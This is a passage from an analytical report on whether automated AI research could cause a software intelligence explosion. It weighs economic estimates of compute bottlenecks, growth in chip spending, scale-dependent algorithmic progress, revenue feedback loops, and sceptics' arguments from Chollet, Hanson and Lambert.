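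The choice strongly affects whether an explosion in the strict sense is possible. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, including chips doesn't change the Jones model's condition for an explosion, so the returns to research, *r*, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* times labour's share of the work must exceed 1, so *r* must exceed 2 if labour and chips have equal shares. Eth and Davidson's lower range for *r* with a fixed stock of chips fits this case. If σ is below 1, software explodes only if each discovery makes the next one easier, in which case human researchers alone could have caused the explosion. They find this fairly implausible.

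Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. With data from 2020 onwards, the two estimates were 1.49 and −0.77, and with only DeepMind's data they were 2.30 and −0.01. A different way of pricing compute gave 0.89 and −0.13. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, the point below which labour and compute are complements. So the evidence for easy substitution is not very robust, even when compute is measured in ordinary units.

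If ordinary units were the right measure of compute, controlling for the size of training runs should have left the estimate of σ unchanged. Instead, the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against using ordinary units, but it doesn't show that compute should be measured in near-frontier experiments.

A more serious problem with the estimate of zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation, so the data can't show what companies do when they have the compute to run more of them. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

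The other figures are rough too. The staff numbers include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used. The data also end before AI did much of the research. At best, they show how well adding human employees can replace chips. They don't cover researchers who are much more capable than any human, or who think fifty times as fast.

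### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024, based on press reports about documents the company showed to investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion running models for users, $3 billion on what it called training, and probably about $2 billion on what it called research. It is unclear how OpenAI separated training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

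The training runs that produced released models accounted for only about $500 million of this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at 9.6%, which leaves about 90% for experiments and other research, such as generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released. No publicly available figure separates the experiments from the rest. Final training runs also took a minority of research and development compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because the chips used for them sit idle more often, between tests.

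By this estimate, OpenAI's research compute was about nine times the compute in its final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third. This error would affect their estimates of σ only if the ratio changed over the decade, and there is no public record of whether it did.

The split also shows that a company would gain little by giving up its final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled them all, it would have had only about 11% more compute for everything else. The $4.5 billion it spent on other compute could have paid for the year's final runs nine more times, or for 900 tests at a hundredth of their combined size. Even a leading company can run only a few large experiments but many small ones, so a lot depends on how much researchers can learn from the small ones.

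### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson's first hope is that AI researchers will learn to predict the results of large training runs from ever smaller tests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the methods. But some discoveries look unimpressive in small tests. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low, so a researcher who could run only small experiments might have dismissed it.

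Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling would then rise as fast as efficiency, and compute would no longer be a fixed input that could stop the acceleration.

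One objection is that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Better algorithms make these experiments and the final training run more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues make this point about Whitfill and Wu's analysis. They conclude that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in step with frontier training runs, but they don't think anyone yet knows whether experiments have to.

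Davidson thinks the sceptic's answer conflicts with the past ten years of algorithmic progress. Over that time, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it hasn't. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero. Something must have made up for the missing large experiments, probably more researchers and many more small experiments. But researchers also had more raw compute every year, which they wouldn't have with a fixed stock of chips.

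AI might also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. On eight AI research tasks, the AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had one Nvidia H100 chip and at most 40 hours of computing. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the paper compares the models with the best human attempt.

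The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach the same score, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration.

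The advantage matters for the CES argument because choosing experiments well has the same effect as owning more chips. A factor of 2.3 would raise a ceiling of 32 to about 74. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Each run also did one experiment at a time on one chip, and the same skill might not save as much when a single test occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

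Reducing wasted chip time would also help, but only as a one-time gain. *ComputeWise* (2026) reports that AI research agents used 52% of their chip time on necessary work and 22% on unnecessary work, while the chips sat idle for the other 26%. Removing all the waste would therefore slightly less than double the useful work. The typical gain would probably be smaller, because the benchmark's nine tasks were all ones where waste had persisted after simple remedies. On shorter lists of jobs, a one-sentence hint or a scheduling program removed most of the waste.

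Davidson gives further reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. He also notes that studies over longer periods find higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of labour and capital. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

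Davidson points out that a ceiling of six, as the manufacturing estimates imply, would mean that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress seven times as fast as today. He finds any ceiling below ten implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. He bases this on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as stopping failed experiments early and optimising every part of the software. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low.

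He also questions whether every kind of progress needs large experiments. The CES formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research. But there may be several routes to better AI, including model-generated data and better tools around existing models, and progress could continue if just one of them avoids the bottleneck.

The Forethought essay puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0, and Davidson concludes that compute would probably not slow an explosion much until its late stages. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He seems to understate the difference, because with 1,000 times today's labour, progress is already three times as fast if ρ is 0 as if it is −0.2. A company could have that much labour almost as soon as AI could do all the research.

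Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that software progress could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He called these numbers very tentative and published them in spring 2025, before measurements like Jaffe and Sherburn's existed.

### Compute to run the researchers

The argument so far leaves out the compute needed to run the AI researchers themselves. Davidson writes that a company with infinitely many AI researchers could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. He means this only to show that labour could in principle replace compute completely, but doing the arithmetic this way would take far more computing than the experiment itself.

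Inference compute therefore sets its own limit on the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, though they allow for a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so even 2 million would be a very large increase.

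This assumes that AI as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than current models, and that it could use all of OpenAI's inference compute, most of which presumably serves customers. A company could use some of its experiment chips instead, but the CES ceiling is proportional to experiment compute, so moving half of those chips would halve the ceiling. OpenAI has reported that coding systems use a rapidly growing share of its research compute, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of any company's research budget goes to running AI researchers.

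Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines what happens when the chips that run AI researchers are fixed in number. He divides research into many tasks, each of which needs some labour. "Capability" in his model is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work AI gets done per unit of inference compute on those tasks. He assumes that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 between them. (This is separate from the elasticity between labour and experiments.)

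If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise output above about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Suppose they can supply nine times as much labour as the human staff. Total labour is then ten times the human level, so research output can't exceed ten times the human level either, even if AI can do nearly every task. With a fixed number of chips, adding AI researchers requires better efficiency.

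A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to research to exceed 1 for efficiency and for capability separately. A high return on one can't make up for a low return on the other, because in the long run the slower of the two sets the speed of progress.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the efficiency of running or training AI is improving at a fixed level of performance. Together they suggest that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the threshold.

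Capability is harder to measure because no one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizon instead. He estimated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributed a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software, which gave a return of 3.45. Using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would raise this to about 4.1. In his model, that would not change the long-run speed, because efficiency improves more slowly than capability.

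Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the draws.

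Most of what could be learned about the outcome would come from knowing how fast AI gets more efficient. Tadepalli's range for this rate is about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so his 49% applies only to companies that never run short of chips for experiments. Adding that constraint could only lower the figure. But the model also treats AI that chooses experiments better than any human as only more efficient at that task. If such AI can get the same results from far fewer experiments, the model may leave out the most important way around a chip shortage.

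## What it costs to keep adding compute

AI developers have for years dealt with chip shortages by buying more chips, but this gets expensive quickly. Benchmark scores rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer that doubled its compute to get one improvement has to double it again to get another of the same size.

The estimate from Cunningham and colleagues of 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute gives a simple formula:

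gain in ECI points = 6.5 × ln(new compute ÷ old compute)

Doubling the compute adds 4.5 points, and using ten times the compute adds about 15, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The table starts from a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion and assumes that algorithms and chip prices don't change.

| Gain in ECI points | Training compute | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
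| 15 | 10 times | $10 billion |
| 30 | 100 times | $100 billion |
| 45 | 1,000 times | $1 trillion |

Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Together, these improvements cut the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of about 4.5 in a year, so a developer that waited a year would pay about $2.2 billion for the first 15 points instead of $10 billion.

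The figure of 6.5 is approximate. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the formula gives a gain of almost 18 points a year. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the trend for models without reasoning at 6 points a year.

Each doubling of a model's time horizon also takes the same multiple of compute, which suggests that the logarithm isn't just a quirk of the index. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that 1% more training compute makes a model's time horizon about 0.45% longer if the algorithms stay the same. At that rate, doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

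### How fast compute is growing

The growth rates below come from the same dashboard, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
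| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | About 3-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, and they can't do so indefinitely. Growth in the stock will probably slow too, settling at about 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

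The fivefold figure for training runs is also less certain for recent models, because companies have published little about their training compute since early 2025. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast in 2026 expected growth to slow within two years and thought it had probably fallen below fivefold already.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Anthropic, which mostly rents its chips, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026,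 three times as much as in 2025.

Computing power grows faster than spending because chips keep improving. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated that American spending on AI compute rose by over 140% in both 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity rose by over 200% a year.

### What could slow it down

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows as long as they can keep taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

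Eventually, growth in compute is limited by how many chips the world makes and by the size of the economy. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, quadrupling compute every year requires spending to rise about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $52 trillion in 2031, around half of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

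Capital may run short. AI spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Investors also prefer to commit money in stages, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. They might pay for a tenfold increase in compute and look at the returns before paying for another. If each tenfold step takes two years to build, compute grows about 3.2-fold a year. If bigger projects stretch that to three years, growth falls to about 2.2-fold a year.

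Developers have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year and that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. At that rate, leading developers would reach the nine-month limit in about 2027. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would then fall to about 3.6-fold unless they added chips faster. A developer that shortened its runs to speed up its design cycle would lose this source of growth sooner.

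Electricity supply has so far kept up with demand from AI data centres. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025 and expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Even if it reaches 12 gigawatts, its growth will have slowed from threefold a year to 2.5-fold.

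Construction already shows signs of falling behind demand. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Local opposition has been a small obstacle by comparison. Cunningham and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 and, over three years, of projects worth $85 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much in about five weeks. Opposition could matter more as the sites get bigger and use more electricity.

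None of these limits would stop AI progress outright. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep getting better. But developers would have to rely more on improving their algorithms.

### Algorithms that need scale

The calculations so far treat better algorithms as a substitute for more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the efficiency gained from better algorithms appears only in large training runs. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and other researchers that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

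Their first method was ablation: removing one improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needs to perform equally well. On a small transformer, most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. These included the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for methods they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

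Researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the trend held up to a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the transformer would need 352 times less compute.

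Dividing compute better between model size and training data also helps more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that model size and data should grow together. Using the formulas from both papers, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient at 2023 scale.

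The improvements that help about equally at any scale multiply efficiency by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. In runs with about a millionth of a typical 2023 compute budget, the same algorithms would be only about 20 times as efficient as those of 2012, which is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought over ten years.

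Developers can appear to make algorithmic progress without discovering anything. Suppose a company trains the same type of modern transformer every year with more and more compute. Its algorithm would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, even though it stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If some of the measured progress in algorithms came from adding compute in this way, estimates of the returns to research, *r*, are too high.

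The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from tiny models to training runs many thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They did not test improvements in data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which another estimate equates to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The switch to transformers alone accounts for 72% of the gain, and one discovery is weak evidence about whether the next important ones will also need scale.

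### What this means for a software intelligence explosion

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how dependence on scale could stop a software intelligence explosion:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*.

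| Algorithms (*A*) | Training compute (*T*) | Capability (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 400 |

Doubling *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability. Making the algorithms another hundred times better after that adds nothing, because the company doesn't have the compute to benefit from the improvement. However strong the returns to research are, capability can't rise above *T*², which is 100 here.

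In the last row, the company has stockpiled better algorithms than it can use, so doubling its compute quadruples capability. AI research that seemed stalled could therefore produce a sudden jump in capability when new chips arrive.

A company could increase the size of its largest training run without adding chips. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a company in that position could make one run about ten times as large by devoting all of that compute to it. It could do this only once, and would have no compute left for experiments during the run.

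Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may still be possible if AI researchers turn to methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### How much a slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimated what would happen to METR's time horizons if compute grew more slowly. Their model has three steps:

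1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve as companies spend more compute on experiments, and research labour makes no difference.
3. Compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate.

Slower growth in compute slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. When human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth rate of compute reduces the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

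The model also implies that time horizons should rise steadily with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. A test of this compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

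The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays get longer still. A one-week time horizon, for example, would come seven years late instead of two.

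These dates are outdated. METR's figure for November 2026 was 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so on that trend the one-month milestone would arrive before the end of 2027, well before compute growth slows in the forecast.

The recent pace also casts doubt on the rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Through 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew a little over threefold a year. Time horizons now grow tenfold a year on METR's new tasks, while OpenAI's spending on compute grows threefold a year, enough to buy perhaps four or five times as much computing. Unless the change of tasks explains the difference, something besides compute must be contributing, such as better reinforcement learning or AI's own help with research.

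The forecast is useful as an estimate of how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly and labour couldn't make up for the missing experiments. It isn't evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because the model rules one out by assuming that labour doesn't matter.

### Revenue that buys chips

The limits on spending would loosen if revenue from AI paid for its growth. Companies already spend this revenue on chips, which they use to build better AI that earns more revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the following quarter.

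A single company can complete this loop quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new chips. Anthropic agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. But this moved existing chips from one developer to another without increasing the industry's total compute. If every developer's revenue rises at once, the developers bid up the price of the same chips until manufacturers make more.

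Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition for this loop. If a company buys training chips in proportion to its revenue, while algorithms and chip prices stay the same, the loop sustains an acceleration by itself when each extra ECI point raises revenue by more than about 15%. Their threshold for research effort is the same, because both equal 1 ÷ 6.5. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year while the best score rose by 14 points a year, or about 8% per point. That gives the revenue loop a strength of about 0.5, half of what it would need to sustain an acceleration.

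The strengths of separate loops add together. The figures for research effort gave the software loop a strength of about 0.56, and adding the revenue loop brings the total to slightly more than 1, the threshold for sustained acceleration, which neither loop reaches alone. This sum is too rough to show that the industry has passed the threshold. It attributes all the growth in revenue to better models, when some came from customers adopting models that already existed, and 0.56 was probably too high. AI companies also get much of their money from investors, who can change their minds faster than customers do. Still, a software loop that would slow down with a fixed supply of chips might keep accelerating if revenue kept paying for more.

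*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. In its model of several research sectors, progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips then help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

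In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This can happen even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation spreads fast enough.

The loop through the wider economy has hardly started. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

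Even a strong economic loop would be slower than the software loop. A company can apply a better algorithm to all its chips as soon as it has retrained its models. To turn a better model into more chips, it first has to earn money from customers or raise it from investors, then wait for the chips and data centres to be built. Each round also adds only a fraction to the existing stock. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that the feedback loops outside software could take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for the software loop. The six years in the simulation are near the fast end of that range.

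## Data, judgement and other limits that sceptics point to

Many sceptics base their case on things that an AI company can't simply buy more of: the surrounding culture that makes a mind useful, research judgement, and records of how people do their work.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, including its books, computers and institutions, and that a brain is one part of this larger system. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and few hard problems to learn from. Chollet argued that no individual could build a mind greater than their own, and he expected that no AI could either.

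He also pointed out that many systems improve themselves without their progress becoming explosive. Science, for example, uses its own results to make new discoveries, yet he thought it advanced at a steady pace while the number of scientists multiplied. In an interview transcribed as AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he explained that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

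Chollet had already quantified the claim about science in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers work one after another with equal effort, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries still within reach. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and assumed that AI rewriting its own code would face the same decline. Its total gains would then approach a ceiling, and progress would fade to nothing unless its resources grew exponentially.

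But his figures don't decline exponentially. If they did, the third researcher would score about 120, not 246. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly with the square root of the effort spent. If AI's research speed is proportional to what it has already discovered, as Chollet assumed, a square-root law gives steady progress until the good discoveries run low. That corresponds to returns to research, *r*, of 0.5, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. His model therefore predicts neither an explosion nor early stagnation. Chollet chose the random distributions because he had no data, so the model is only an illustration.

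Yudkowsky answered the 2017 essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where he worked.) He agreed that every mind needs some experience of its environment but saw no reason to think it needs a lot. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip this chance of being heads:

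(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The rule uses no prior information about the coin, yet within a few hundred flips it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. People can handle a wider range of sequences because they also notice patterns such as strictly alternating heads and tails. Yudkowsky saw no reason why humans should be the most general learners possible.

He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that started without any human games and surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. This shows that AI can sometimes do without human culture. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. Nobody has a simulator that is as easy to use for running a company, or for finding out whether a new training method works at full scale.

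Chollet had claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast while their computers stayed the same speed, research might go 50 times as fast. His guess is optimistic even compared with the CES formula, which, with equal weights, gives at most a 32-fold speedup unless ρ is positive.

Whether AI progress in 2026 has been steady, as Chollet would predict, depends on the scale used to measure it. The best ECI score has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024 while compute has grown exponentially, which is the pattern he described. METR's time horizon doesn't fit that pattern, because it has also grown exponentially. Mathematics is harder to reconcile with his view, since he wrote in 2017 that it was advancing little faster than in 1920. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,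 2026) lists recent AI results that include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force. The systems behind such results learned from human mathematics, so Chollet may be right about where their ability came from even though he was wrong about the pace.

### Innovation spread across an economy

In the 2008 exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that innovation comes from many small contributions by people and firms across an economy. To race ahead, one AI system would have to innovate more than everyone else combined, while others copied or bought its best ideas. He expected AI to improve along with the economy around it.

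Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet also responds to this, using the example of Kasparov versus the World, an online match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together with advice from four chess masters. Yudkowsky argues that minds that communicate slowly combine their abilities poorly, so a single system might beat a large group. But everyone in the match worked on the same problem, whereas an economy divides thousands of problems among specialists.

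So far, the leading AI companies have stayed close in capability, as Hanson would predict. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had nearly equal ECI scores, and several AI systems reportedly got perfect scores on the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad problems. Ideas also spread between companies. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a smaller company can in effect multiply its compute severalfold by training on a leading model's output.

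Hanson's argument implies a limit on how far one company can get ahead, but not on the pace of the whole industry. If ideas spread easily, companies could together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone, as in Burtsev's example of two companies. The leading group may also be shrinking. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says two or three companies are consolidating their hold on the best models.

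### Friction inside AI companies

Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. He argues that a takeoff requires a feedback loop that runs by itself, produces larger gains each time and loses no efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent all three, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Much of the friction arises because AI can optimise only narrow targets. An agent can lower a model's error at predicting text, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, the automated search for better network designs, during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

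Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to try the same ideas. In METR's test on the GPT-2 contest, agents soon ran out of improvements, which supports Lambert's view.

Lambert went further and said that directing 10,000 AI workers at one problem would be nearly impossible. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, so his claim is too strong for problems with a clear test of success. It may still hold for building a general AI model, where many improvements have to work together and no single test shows whether researchers have succeeded.

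The last source of friction is organisational. People decide which projects get compute, and Lambert doubts that they would give AI billions of dollars' worth for its own experiments. He thinks this would slow progress only slightly. It matters more to people who fear losing control of AI, because a company can still stop if its people have to approve each large experiment.

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the model he used, from Cunningham and colleagues, that corresponds to a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 from their own figures. At a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, feedback would eventually make progress only 11 to 25% faster.

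Naam's case depends heavily on the gap between extrapolated time horizons and those that companies reported from internal work. He infers that impressive gains on tests bring much smaller gains in research, and that those research gains shrink further as ideas get harder to find. He adds that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to maintain the current pace.

The lower end of his range is plausible, because allowing for the large share of research effort that goes into experiments cut the response to about 3% per ECI point, a fifth of the threshold. Later evidence suggests a slightly stronger loop. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, as METR's November assessment suggested, and the doubling took the same 16 points, the loop's strength is about 0.28, still less than a third of what it needs to sustain itself.

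Naam's claim that there are no signs of runaway acceleration is harder to assess. METR's doubling time has roughly halved, and ECI scores are rising faster than they did before reasoning models. But people invented reasoning models, so some of the acceleration came from a new method rather than from AI improving AI. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

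### Work that computers can't check

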